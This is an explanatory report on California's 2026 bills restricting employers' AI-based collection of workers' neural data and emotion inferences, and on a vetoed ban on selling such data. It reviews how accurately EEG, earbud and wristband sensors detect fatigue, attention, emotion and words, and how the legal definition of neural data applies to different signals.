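# California's 2026 limits on workplace brain monitoring and the sale of neural data

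## What California did in 2026 and the background needed to follow it

In August 2026 the California Legislature passed two bills covering neural data, which devices measure from the human nervous system. Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883) bars employers from using surveillance tools with artificial intelligence (AI) to collect neural data from their employees or to read employees' emotions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. AB 1542 would have banned businesses from selling any sensitive personal information, including neural data. Newsom vetoed it on September 27, calling the "categorical ban" "a step too far," according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. California will therefore start 2027 without a ban on selling neural data.

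Both bills follow from a 2024 change to privacy law. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's general privacy law for businesses, lets people restrict what businesses do with their "sensitive personal information", such as Social Security numbers. Senate Bill 1223 (SB 1223), by Senator Josh Becker, added neural data to that category, as Becker's office announced in the California Senate's *Senate committee overwhelmingly approves landmark Neurorights Act*. California law defines neural data as information from measuring activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, not information inferred from nonneural sources. Senators passed the bill 38 to 0. Until now, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024), other people could only infer someone's thoughts from their actions, though better sensors may change that.

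### Timeline

The dates for AB 1883 come from CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which collects the bill's history and the committees' analyses. The dates for AB 1542 come from GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026), and the 2024 date comes from The Japan Times (2024).

- **September 2024:** Newsom signs SB 1223, which makes neural data sensitive personal information.
- **2025:** Newsom vetoes SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work. AB 1221, an earlier and wider surveillance bill, stalls in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.
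- **January 5, 2026:** Assemblymember Christopher Ward introduces AB 1542.
- **February 12:** Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, who also wrote AB 1221, introduces AB 1883.
- **May 27:** The Assembly passes AB 1883 by 52 to 12.
- **August 28:** The Senate passes AB 1883 by 28 to 9 and AB 1542 by 31 to 4.
- **August 30:** The Assembly takes its final votes and approves AB 1883 by 56 to 8 and AB 1542 by 44 to 19.
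- **September 27:** Newsom vetoes AB 1542.
- **September 30:** Newsom signs AB 1883.
- **January 1, 2027:** AB 1883 is due to take effect.

AB 1883 does not set a start date, so it takes effect in January under the usual rule for such bills, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) sets out next to the final text. New California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) rules for businesses that use AI to make significant decisions about people also begin to apply in January. These rules cover systems that use brain data, according to LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, which the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters wrote in August 2026, while both bills were still in the Senate.

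The September 30 version of AB 1883 is the best source for what the bill says. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still lists bans on facial recognition and on inferences from a person's gait, both of which were dropped. News coverage can also mislead, by omission. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data but does not mention neural data.

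### How a bill becomes law in California

To pass, a bill needs a majority in both the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate. In each house it goes first to policy committees, which judge its substance. AB 1883 passed the Assembly's labor committee in March and its privacy committee in April. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which may place it on the suspense file, a list of costlier bills that the committee decides on all at once some weeks later. A bill can die there without a floor vote, as happened to AB 1898, a 2026 proposal to make employers tell workers about AI tools.

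The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that AB 1883 would cost $2.6 million in its first year and $2.5 million a year after that. The money would go to the office of the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces the Labor Code. The bill went onto the suspense file in both houses and came off with amendments each time. The Senate amendments removed the private right of action, which would have let workers sue without waiting for a public authority.

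When the second house changes a bill, the first house must accept the changes before the bill can go to the governor. This step is called concurrence. The Assembly held its concurrence vote on AB 1883 on August 30. By then the Senate had cut the bill down considerably, and four more Assembly members supported it than in May, while four fewer opposed it.

The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. AB 1542 passed the Senate with enough votes for an override, but its 44 votes in the Assembly were ten short. Overrides are rare, according to GovBuddy.

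Newsom signed AB 1883 as part of a package on AI at work, on the last day he had to act on bills before leaving office in January. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored AB 1883, the other bills bar employers from using AI to discipline or fire people without human oversight, require more information about layoffs that AI causes, and ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

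### What the devices measure

Neurotechnology refers to devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord. The peripheral nervous system is the nerves that branch off from them, carrying commands to the muscles and sensations back from the skin and organs. Nerve cells in both systems signal with small electrical changes, which most of these devices detect.

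How well a device picks up the brain's electrical signals depends mostly on how close it is to the brain. Surgeons place implants in or on the brain, where electrodes can record small groups of cells and sometimes single ones. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses sensors on the scalp or in the ear. The signal that reaches them through the skull is the blurred sum of activity from a very large number of cells. It measures a few tens of millionths of a volt, less than the signal from a blink or a clenched jaw.

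Electromyography (EMG) measures electrical activity in muscles. When a person decides to move a finger, motor nerves trigger this activity in the hand and forearm, and a wristband can detect it. Software can then treat the movement, or even a barely visible twitch, as a click. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a system that lets a person's brain communicate with or control an external device.

Software has to learn what tiredness looks like in these recordings, usually from labeled examples. A developer asks volunteers, some rested and some short of sleep, to wear the headband for hours, then cuts the recordings into stretches of a few seconds and labels each one. The label might come from the volunteer's own rating of tiredness or from how slowly he or she reacted to a light at that moment.

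The program then reduces each stretch to a set of numbers, such as how strong the slow waves are compared with the fast ones (slower waves tend to grow as people get drowsy). In the simplest version, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The program can then score signals from people it wasn't trained on, and an alarm goes off if the score for "tired" passes a threshold that the developer or the customer chose.

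The program's score indicates how closely a stretch of signal resembles stretches that somebody once marked as tired. The program will score any signal it receives, including one from a person quite unlike the volunteers or from a headband that has slipped. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone as tired catches more tired people but also flags more who are wide awake. Whether the products on sale work as advertised "remains an open question", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026).

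The committee's main example of such a product is SmartCap, a fatigue monitor from the mine-safety supplier Wenco. It uses an EEG band worn on the head and warns the wearer when alertness drops. The readings also go to a cloud management application, and Wenco states that the data belongs to the customer, which in a mine or trucking company is the employer. Much of the argument in Sacramento arises because the device that keeps a driver from falling asleep also gives the employer a record of the driver's alertness.

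### Who makes them, and for whom

Several of the best-known neurotechnology companies are in California. Neuralink and Science Corporation make brain implants. Cognixion, in Santa Barbara, makes a headset that has brain sensors and displays information over the wearer's view. People with neurological disorders such as ALS, which gradually takes away muscle control, can use it to message colleagues on Slack or send email through Outlook.

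Emotiv, a San Francisco company, sells earbuds that measure electrical activity in the brain. In September 2024, Meta publicly tested a wristband that lets the wearer control an augmented reality display with nerve signals. Meta has since begun to connect its Neural Band to smart glasses.

Nobody in the debate wants to stop the medical uses. LAist lists devices that help blind people see and people with paralysis speak, and a California Senate fact sheet on brain-computer interfaces mentions restoring mobility to paralyzed patients. The federal Food and Drug Administration has granted many neurotechnology companies "breakthrough device" status, which shortens the time to market. But medical and workplace uses can overlap. Cognixion's headset helps someone with ALS communicate, which also makes it possible for them to do their job.

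Uses that serve the employer are mostly at the trial stage. Emotiv described three to CalMatters. The software company SAP used brain activity to tailor staff training, Dell used it to tailor break schedules, and the property firm JLL studied whether office layouts affect performance. Kim Old, Emotiv's chief commercial officer, called all three experiments and said the company opposes covert or coercive monitoring. But in its letter to the committee, the labor federation quoted Emotiv marketing that told employers that knowing a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" is the key to a better return on investment.

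### What worried the bill's supporters

LAist describes neurotechnology as something few Californians have used and many have probably never heard of. "You'd rather not have horror stories," Bryan told CalMatters, explaining that he wanted to deal with predictable problems before they reached the workplace.

That fits the part of his bill on neural data better than the part on emotions. Software that judges emotion from a voice or a face needs no contact with the nervous system, and it is already used on some workers. In a July 2026 interview for KALW's *New bill aims to regulate invasive technology* (2026), Bryan gave the example of call center staff whose employers may require them to use emotion recognition tools. His office and the federation said that two insurers, MetLife and Humana, used a Verint system that checked whether call center workers sounded happy and receptive and showed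 supervisors which workers had needed the most correction.

Fears about brain data concern future harms. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, thinks workers may start to censor themselves and avoid even thinking about things that could upset an employer, such as organizing a union. Even an inaccurate device could have this effect if workers believed it worked.

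In its letter, the federation warns that employers could "extrapolate the private opinions and feelings of workers" who never chose to share them. Sara Flocks of the federation compared the prospect to the Industrial Revolution, when the drive to get more work out of each worker led to poor working conditions.

Alexander Kies, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, expects the change to come gradually. He thinks employers will begin with fatigue, where the case for monitoring is strongest, and then find management uses for data they already have. An electric power company in China has reportedly sent employees home, or taken them off critical posts, after warnings from sensors in their hats. On the facts given, this may well have been a safety measure, but it was also a management decision about someone's working day based on a sensor score.

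The worry about sales is more immediate because companies are choosing their business models now. Workers in the industry have told Farahany that their employers are deciding between subscriptions, expensive devices, and cheap devices funded by customers' brain data. A 2024 study by Stephen Damianos of the Neurorights Foundation, a group that favors more regulation, found that two thirds of the companies it surveyed allowed data sharing with third parties. Farahany thought a ban on sales might keep small firms from choosing the third model, but doubted it would matter much to a company the size of Meta, which can keep the data and use it for its own advertising.

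Farahany told CalMatters that, for now, neural data reveals less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate do. She expects that to change as the sensors and the AI that interprets their data improve.

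## What nervous-system sensors can reveal about a worker

Farahany's judgment holds for most of what an employer might want to know, with fatigue as a partial exception. Sensors on the scalp or in the ear can often detect drowsiness. They are worse at measuring attention, workload and emotion, and there is little evidence that a device worn at work can identify a mental illness. As of 2025, researchers could not turn a person's spontaneous thoughts into sentences, even with electrodes inside the brain.

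### Fatigue

Much of the evidence on fatigue comes from driving simulators. *DeltaGateNet* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new detection program on EEG recordings from 23 people who each drove a simulated car for about two hours with 17 electrodes on their scalps. Eye-tracking glasses measured how far the drivers' eyelids had closed, and each eight-second stretch of EEG was labeled alert, semi-fatigued or fatigued based on that measurement.

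The program labeled 81.9% of the stretches correctly when the researchers trained and tested it on the same drivers, but only 55.6% when they tested it on drivers left out of the training. Because some labels were more common than others, the 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random is too low a baseline. A simplified version of the program scored 43.7%, apparently by giving nearly every stretch the same label. The full program's score on new drivers was only about 12 points higher.

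The program did better on the easier question of whether a driver was drowsy. In another set of recordings, 11 people wore 30 electrodes and steered a simulated car that drifted out of its lane at unpredictable moments. If a driver was slow to correct the drift, the three seconds of EEG before the drift counted as drowsy. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The program scored 96.8% on drivers whose data it had already seen and 83.2% on new drivers.

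Earbuds can also detect drowsiness. For *Wireless ear EEG to monitor drowsiness* (2024), Kaveh, Schwendeman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recorded 35 hours of signals from nine volunteers who wore electrodes in both ears while playing a dull reaction game. Volunteers counted as drowsy only if they reported feeling sleepy and took more than twice as long to react as at the start. The best program was right 93.3% of the time on people left out of its training, and about as often on people included in it. Because the volunteers were alert most of the time, a program that always answered "alert" would have scored higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

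An earbud may be nearly as accurate as an electrode cap. The review *Recent Progress in In-Ear EEG Technology and Its Emerging Real-World Applications* cites a simulated driving experiment in which in-ear sensors reached 88.3% accuracy and scalp sensors reached 87.0%.

The Berkeley result shows that accuracy doesn't have to drop with new people, but the test conditions were favorable. The volunteers were all between 18 and 27. They had skipped caffeine and stayed seated in a quiet office so that movement wouldn't disrupt the signal.

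### Why accuracy falls with new people and in real workplaces

A program trained on a group of people learns what tiredness looks like in those people. Other people have differently shaped brains and skulls, different resting rhythms, and slightly different electrode positions. If the program already has recordings of the person it is assessing, it can use that person's particular patterns. In the two-hour drives, the training and test data came from the same drive, so the program could also use that day's electrode placement. An employer who puts the headband on the same worker another day wouldn't have that advantage.

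How well a program reads EEG can vary greatly from person to person. In *Temporal Context and Architecture* (2026), a benchmark for reading EEG recorded in naturalistic conditions, the better program scored an average of 55.9% on people it had not trained on, with individual tests ranging from 21% to 100%. An employer can learn very little from that average about how well the program will work on any one worker.

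Meta's researchers measured the same problem at the wrist. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025), they trained a separate gesture-recognition program for each of 100 people. For 98 of them, their own program worked better than any of the other 99. The same gesture made by two people could look as different in the recordings as two different gestures.

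Meta largely avoided this drop in accuracy with strangers by training its programs on recordings from as many as 6,627 people per task. EEG studies usually have a few dozen participants at most. The drop may therefore shrink once a company has brain recordings from thousands of people, and lawmakers would be unwise to treat it as a permanent safeguard. Developers can also have a program adjust to each new driver while it runs, as in *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).

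Using these sensors outside the laboratory adds other problems. Workers move, sweat, talk and chew, all of which can disturb the signal. Drowsiness also has different causes, and a program trained on people who were bored in a simulator may not recognize somebody who is sleepy after a night shift or from medication. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) attributes this weakness to training on a single experiment.

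Few researchers have tested workers. *Simultaneous detection of physical and mental fatigue using limited-channel EEG* lists studies of oil workers, construction workers, equipment operators and crane drivers, each with 12 to 16 participants. It also notes that the multi-electrode devices common in laboratories are too uncomfortable for construction workers to wear for long, so the devices they will tolerate on site have fewer electrodes.

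### Why most alarms can be false

Even a drowsiness detector that stays accurate at work can give mostly false alarms if drowsiness is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of drowsy people it flags, and its specificity is the share of alert people it does not flag.

Suppose a trucking company runs 1,000 shifts, and the driver becomes dangerously drowsy in 2% of them. The company's detector classifies each shift once, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

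| | Drowsy shifts | Alert shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 18 of the 20 drowsy drivers. It also flags 98 drivers who were fine, so only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 15.5%, are true. In general:

share of true alarms = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

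Here "rate" is how often drowsiness occurs. With the numbers above, the share of alarms that are true is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098). Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10 and make nearly two thirds of all alarms true. For rare events, specificity therefore matters much more than overall accuracy. A device that never sounded an alarm would be right about 98% of these shifts but would detect no drowsy workers.

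SmartCap's own test figures look similar. *SmartCap Validation* (Bongers, 2015) presents an evaluation of the headband by a sleep laboratory at the University of Chile. Daniel Bongers was then the manufacturer's chief technology officer, and a division of the copper company Codelco had asked for the study. The researchers confirmed that the band picks up genuine EEG and that its fatigue scores follow the expected daily rhythm.

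They also used results from an earlier Monash University assessment to work out how many alarms would be false. In 6.25% of that data, people had failed to respond for at least 12 seconds, almost certainly because they were asleep. With a threshold low enough to catch every such lapse, 80% of alarms could be false. A stricter threshold would catch about 95% of the lapses, and 74% of alarms could be false.

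The researchers warned that these figures don't transfer directly to the headband in the field, which combines its readings differently. An alarm without a lapse may also be justified, since the wearer could have been close to nodding off. SmartCap Technologies' *Fatigue Levels* similarly tells customers that level 4, the highest the product displays, means a raised risk of a microsleep, not that one has happened or is about to. Still, Bongers's cover letter listed the favorable findings and left out the false alarms.

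False alarms may be acceptable in a mine, because an unnecessary break takes only ten minutes of a haul truck driver's time, while a driver who falls asleep may kill somebody. The same error rate is much harder to defend if the employer records the alarms in a worker's personnel file.

### Attention, workload and emotion

The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes an in-ear sensor that researchers used to identify which of the competing speakers a listener was following, with 84% accuracy. With two voices, which such experiments commonly use, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

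That result is impressive for a device in the ear canal, but narrow. The researchers knew which sounds the listener could hear and only had to find out which one the listener was following. An employer who wants to know whether an accountant is concentrating on a spreadsheet doesn't have a short list of known possibilities to choose from.

Workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task uses, is harder to verify than fatigue. A tired person's eyelids droop and reactions slow, so researchers can check sensor readings against these visible signs. For workload, they usually compare readings from an easy task and a hard one that they designed, and a program that can tell those two apart may fail on ordinary office work.

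Programs designed to measure workload can also do poorly on people they weren't trained on. Yip and colleagues compared their own program with others on the three-label fatigue test, including the one from *Modified TSception for Analyzing Driver Drowsiness and Mental Workload from EEG* (2025). That program scored 79.8% on drivers it had been trained on and 42.2% on other drivers, slightly less than a program would get by always choosing the most common label. The test covered only fatigue, but a program that fails it on drivers it wasn't trained on needs separate proof before anyone trusts it to measure such drivers' workload.

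For emotion, the labels typically come from volunteers who watch film clips or listen to music and then say how they felt. A strong reaction to a sad film is very different from a worker's mild irritation in a meeting, and workers have reasons to hide what they feel. *In-ear EEG wearables for brain activity assessment and cognitive rehabilitation*, another review, describes sleep and vigilance as the most mature use of ear sensors. Work on mental and emotional states is third in its ranking by number of studies, behind epilepsy.

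A system may also identify an emotion correctly by detecting muscle activity rather than brain activity. Electrodes on the forehead or in the ear pick up muscle signals from smiling, frowning and clenching the jaw. A program could learn to recognize a frown and appear to have detected anger in the brain. This also complicates the legal question of what counts as neural data.

### Mental illness

CalMatters reports that analysis of brain data can detect depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, which could lead to discrimination in hiring or firing. It cites no study or accuracy figure for either condition. Kaveh and colleagues mention depression only as something earbuds might help researchers track in the future.

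When an illness is rare, a positive screening result is also less reliable. A test may find a real average difference between 50 patients and 50 healthy volunteers, but half the people in that group are ill. In a workforce where far fewer are, the same test would flag many healthy people, and employers could act on those results without ever learning which were wrong.

Information about a worker's physical health is easier to obtain. EU-OSHA's *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a 2024 case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes a fatigue headband. The agency doesn't name the product, but the description matches SmartCap. In any given workforce, 4% to 7% of wearers account for 75% of all risk events. According to the case study, some of them may discover that they have sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during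 sleep. Finding this out could be very good for their health, but it also means that a list of who sets off the most alarms can hint at a medical condition, even though nobody set out to diagnose one.

### Words

The strongest results on words come from people with brain implants. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University, describes work with four people whom ALS or a stroke had left unable to speak intelligibly. Surgeons had placed small grids of electrodes in the part of their brains that controls movement, including the movements used in speech. The researchers asked them to imagine saying words without trying to move.

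The researchers began with seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one participant, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, a simple program identified the imagined word 72.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% when she tried to say it aloud. Three participants then imagined whole sentences that the researchers had given them, and a program wrote these out in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the program got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong, depending on the participant. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only two participants tried, the error rate was between 26% and 54%.

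Kunz and colleagues also tried to decode thoughts they had not scripted for participants. Two participants counted colored shapes on a screen, and the program picked up numbers that rose as the count went on. When participants thought freely in response to a prompt, such as one about a favorite movie quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and the researchers could not recover complete, intelligible sentences.

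People with implants still face a privacy risk. A program trained only on attempted speech could pick up some inner speech, so a device meant for talking might output words that its user wanted to keep private. The team tried training the program to treat imagined speech as silence and, separately, keeping it locked until the user imagined a keyword. In tests with one participant, the program detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy.

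None of this shows that an earbud can read thoughts. The implants recorded small groups of cells, while an earbud picks up only the blurred sum of signals from a great many. The participants also cooperated by supplying up to an hour of imagined sentences, on top of earlier recordings of attempted speech, so that the program could learn what each sound looked like in their brains. A worker who wants to keep thoughts private from an employer is unlikely to do the same.

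Researchers have also made progress without surgery. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy, Zhang and colleagues at Meta decoded sentences from brain activity as people typed them. But typing is a deliberate movement, and the typists had a definite sentence to produce. In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, wrote that brain-computer interfaces could not "read a person's complete thoughts" then or in the near future, and could not serve as accurate lie detectors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025) quoted this to lawmakers, and the Stanford results, which appeared four months later, are consistent with it.

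Meta's wristband can produce usable text because it detects commands the brain has already sent to the hand. Kaifosh and Reardon had participants turn their wrists, make nine finger and thumb gestures, and write with an imaginary pen. The programs classified gestures and handwriting with more than 90% accuracy for people whose data wasn't used in training. Random guessing among the nine gestures would be right about 11% of the time.

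In a live test, 20 new users wrote at a median of 20.9 words per minute without first training the program on their own signals. People who wrote similar phrases with a finger on a surface reached 25.1 words per minute.

The wristband records what the wearer's hand is doing or about to do. A person who thinks of a sentence but makes no move to write it sends no command for the band to detect. An employer with access to the signals might learn what a worker wrote or clicked. That is serious, but it resembles keystroke logging more than mind reading.

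### What employers have used so far

SmartCap has the best-documented history in workplaces. The EU-OSHA case study describes an Australian mining operation that made the headband compulsory in 2012 for the operators of 83 haul trucks. Alarms went to a central control room, whose staff could intervene. The case study reports that fatigue incidents then fell "to almost zero", but it doesn't give the number of incidents or compare the operation with similar mines. The operation already had a program for managing fatigue, so the headband may explain only part of the drop.

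Independent evidence is scarce across the industry. Bongers's *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies* reports that internal validation studies are rarely independent and that no standard method existed for testing such devices in the field. The Chilean evaluation is useful because outsiders did it, but its laboratory part had only 15 participants.

The reports from China describe firmer consequences for workers but give less detail. One concerns the power company that reportedly sent employees home. In another, a 2023 article that the Senate committee quoted, Farahany wrote that train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai line wear brain sensors throughout the working day. Neither account includes how accurate the sensors are, how many people they flag or what happens to a worker after a false alarm. The accounts are evidence that employers have acted on brain data,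 but not that the data was right.

The only account of Emotiv's work with SAP, Dell and JLL comes from Emotiv, which told CalMatters what each company had used brain data for. The article doesn't give the number of participants, the accuracy or any results. Emotiv's statements do show that large employers were curious enough to try brain data.

### Whether other data reveals more

Farahany is clearly right that other data reveals more about a worker's words and opinions than neural data does. Keystroke-logging software records a message exactly as the worker typed it. Even a surgical implant with cooperating users got at least a quarter of the words wrong when it used a full vocabulary. Social media posts can show directly what somebody thinks of unions or management, and no EEG headband comes close to that.

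It is less clear whether nervous-system sensors reveal more about fatigue than other data does. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) reports 88% accuracy from data about how the vehicle moves, with no sensor on the driver. Yip and colleagues got 83.2% from EEG when they tested people their model had not been trained on, but the two studies used different recordings and labels, so the figures don't show which method is better. The vehicle study also repeated several earlier experiments and in some cases got significantly different results, so small differences in accuracy don't mean much in this field.

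Kaveh and colleagues give reasons to prefer sensors on the body. Rough roads can set off false alarms in steering sensors, and sunglasses can block cameras that watch the eyes. They write that electrical recordings generally detect drowsiness most accurately, but they count signals from the eyes and muscles as well as the brain, and their own program also checked for eye movements. Their claim therefore doesn't show that brain signals alone would be more accurate than a heart rate monitor.

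For now, an employer can learn more about what workers think by monitoring their keyboards than by monitoring their brains, but has reason to consider EEG for detecting when they are about to fall asleep. More data could make brain sensors better at revealing thoughts, just as it improved the wristband, but an earbud's electrodes would still have to record from outside the skull.

### Whether safety monitoring spreads

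Kies expects fatigue monitoring to spread into management. He studies how consumers react to employees who use neurotechnology, so his prediction about employers is an informed guess rather than a research finding. The EU-OSHA case study gives the prediction some support.

The headband first warns the wearer, who can sit up or take a break. If the wearer stays at level 4 for two minutes, an alarm goes to the employer, who decides when to intervene. Supervisors can also get text messages and emails and see each vehicle and worker on a map. They can use a dashboard of company-wide trends to help structure shifts. As incident rates fall, customers extend the system to more areas and vehicles.

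Most of this still serves safety. Changing a roster because drivers get drowsy at 4 a.m. is a management decision that most drivers would probably welcome. The case study doesn't report an employer using the scores to discipline anyone or set pay. Workers do fear such uses, and people in the industry call this fear "get tired and get fired".

Emotiv's experiments dealt with training, breaks and office layout, which were management questions from the start. They suggest that some employers won't need to begin with safety before moving on to management, the progression Kies describes.

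The errors would also do more harm in management than in safety. The Chilean researchers compared two night-shift workers whose scores rose and fell in a similar pattern, although the headband rated one of them as tired far more often. They couldn't tell whether that worker was less fit for the job or just had a different EEG. Random false alarms even out over a few months, but an error caused by a person's normal brain rhythms repeats on every shift, so that person always looks tired on a supervisor's dashboard. The few workers who set off most of the alarms may include some with sleep apnea and some whom the program misreads, and a supervisor can't tell them apart from the scores.

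EU-OSHA advises manufacturers not to design the algorithm to measure performance, and to build in mechanisms that limit employers to the intended use. For now, the headband's developer encourages customers to commit in writing not to use the system against their workers, which leaves the decision to each employer.

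## Deciding whether a signal counts as neural data

An employer can use either a headband that records brain waves or a camera that films the eyelids to infer that a driver is tired. In California, only the headband's readings are neural data, because the legal definition depends on where the information comes from, not what it reveals.

The definition of neural data comes from SB 1223, which became law on September 28, 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1223* (2024), and took effect in January 2025. AB 1883 repeats the definition for the workplace. Its final text on GovBuddy changes only one word of the CCPA's wording, replacing "consumer's" with "employee's".

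### Three tests

Information has to pass three tests to count as neural data:

1. Measurement: it must be "information that is generated by measuring" something.
2. Nervous system: the thing measured must be the activity of a person's "central or peripheral nervous system".
3. Inference: the information must be "not inferred from nonneural information".

The measurement test excludes information that people disclose themselves. A worker who complains to a supervisor about a bad night's sleep, for example, has revealed tiredness without anyone measuring it. A device that stimulates nerves without recording from them doesn't produce neural data either.

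The nervous-system test is broad. The peripheral nervous system includes the nerves that carry commands to the muscles and also the autonomic nerves, which regulate heart rate, digestion and breathing without conscious effort. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in its 2024 analysis of SB 1223 that all human behavior ultimately results from nervous system activity. Without the inference test as a further limit, almost any measurement of a person could have become sensitive personal information.

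Neither law defines "nonneural information", so the committee's analysis is the best guide to its meaning. The committee treated the "downstream physical effects" of nerve activity as nonneural, and gave pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples. It treated the effects that nerve cells have on their immediate surroundings, such as electrical activity, chemical signals and energy use, as neural. The committee noted that scientists rarely measure brain activity itself, so a definition that left out these nearby effects would have covered very little.

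The resulting distinction is narrow. Some headbands shine near-infrared light through the forehead to track oxygen in the brain's blood. The committee listed that technique as a source of neural data, even though the sensor measures blood. A watch that shines light into the wrist to count pulses also measures blood, but its readings are probably not neural data.

CalPrivacy's staff accepted the same distinction. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) repeated the committee's examples to the agency's board and recommended that it support the bill. Still, a committee analysis is not part of the law, and a court could draw the line elsewhere.

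### Six signals

The answers below are a reading of the law based on the definition's wording and the committee's examples. They are not court or agency rulings.

| Signal | Measurement test | Nervous-system test | Inference test | Neural data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG from an earbud | Passes | Passes (central) | Passes | Yes |
| EMG from a wristband | Passes | Probably passes (peripheral) | Disputed | Hard case, probably yes |
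| Heart rate | Passes | Doubtful, since nerves only adjust the heartbeat | Probably fails | Hard case, probably no |
| Eye tracking | Passes | Fails, since a camera records the eye | Fails | No |
| Facial expression | Passes | Fails, since a camera records the face | Fails | No |
| Keystrokes | Passes | Fails, since software records the keys | Fails | No |

EEG is the clearest case of neural data, but an earbud that records it also picks up muscle signals, and a program might use only those. The program's maker could then argue that its output comes from motor activity and is therefore nonneural. An employer would be taking a risk by relying on that argument, because the earbud still records brain waves.

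EMG is harder to classify because the committee treated motor activity as nonneural. But motor nerves trigger the muscle signals that a wristband records, so the recording closely follows the nerves' signals, even when the hand barely moves. "Motor activity" more naturally means the movement itself, which a camera or motion sensor could detect.

The history of SB 1223 also favors counting EMG as neural data. The committee's analysis quoted a passage on neurotechnology that mentioned a startup Facebook had bought to develop a wristband for controlling phones and computers. TechNet, a trade association writing for a coalition of industry groups, asked lawmakers to limit the bill to technologies that measure brain activity directly, but the legislature kept the peripheral nervous system in the definition. If EMG didn't count, "peripheral" would cover few devices that a consumer or an employer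 is likely to buy.

On this reading, the legal status of a sentence can depend on how someone writes it. A worker who writes it with an imaginary pen while wearing Meta's wristband generates neural data, whereas the keystrokes from typing the same sentence are ordinary personal information.

Heart rate resembles EMG in one way, because autonomic nerves speed the heart up and slow it down. But the heart has its own pacemaker cells and can beat without those nerves, whereas a hand muscle cut off from its nerve can't make a deliberate movement. The committee's list of nonneural examples doesn't include heart rate, but it does include breathing rate, which the autonomic nerves also regulate.

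Some apps estimate stress from small variations in the time between heartbeats. Although this estimate concerns the nervous system, the definition excludes it because the app infers it from the heart.

Eye tracking, facial expressions and keystrokes are easier to classify, largely because of the inference test. TechNet had warned that data about how someone moves a mouse could become sensitive, since the brain controls the hand through peripheral nerves. It had the same concern about car safety systems that watch a driver's eyes and posture for signs of fatigue. A camera or a mouse records only physical effects, so the inference test excludes both examples. TechNet also objected that peripheral signals can't reveal a person's inner thoughts. That is a fair point about wristbands, but the definition doesn't require information to reveal a thought.

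### Whether a fatigue score is still neural data

A supervisor who uses a product like SmartCap usually sees a worker's fatigue level, not the brain waves it is calculated from. If fatigue levels were not neural data, a company could delete the brain-wave recordings, keep the levels and avoid any duty that applies only to neural data.

The score is better read as neural data, because nobody can produce it without measuring the brain, which makes it information generated by that measurement. The definition also specifically excludes inferences from nonneural information, which would be unnecessary if it already left out all inferences. The Assembly committee's 2026 analysis of AB 1883 also treated SmartCap, which produces such scores, as an example of neural data collection.

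There is also a reasonable argument that the score is not neural data, because measuring the brain produces voltages and a separate program then produces the score. The CCPA lists inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone as a separate category of personal information. Lawmakers could have included such inferences in the definition of neural data but didn't.

The CCPA's wording adds a difficulty that AB 1883 does not have. The CCPA classes "personal information that reveals neural data" as sensitive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) noted when SB 1223 passed. Nobody can reconstruct a person's brain waves from a 4 on a fatigue scale, so if the score is not itself neural data, it hardly reveals any. The score could still be sensitive because the CCPA also protects information that a business collects and analyzes concerning a person's health.

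Whether a score counts as neural data matters less under the workplace law, because AB 1883's ban applies to collecting neural data, and a headband has to collect EEG before it can calculate a score. An employer who receives only the scores is still using a tool that records brain activity. The question matters more later, when a company wants to keep the score, combine it with other records or pass it on.

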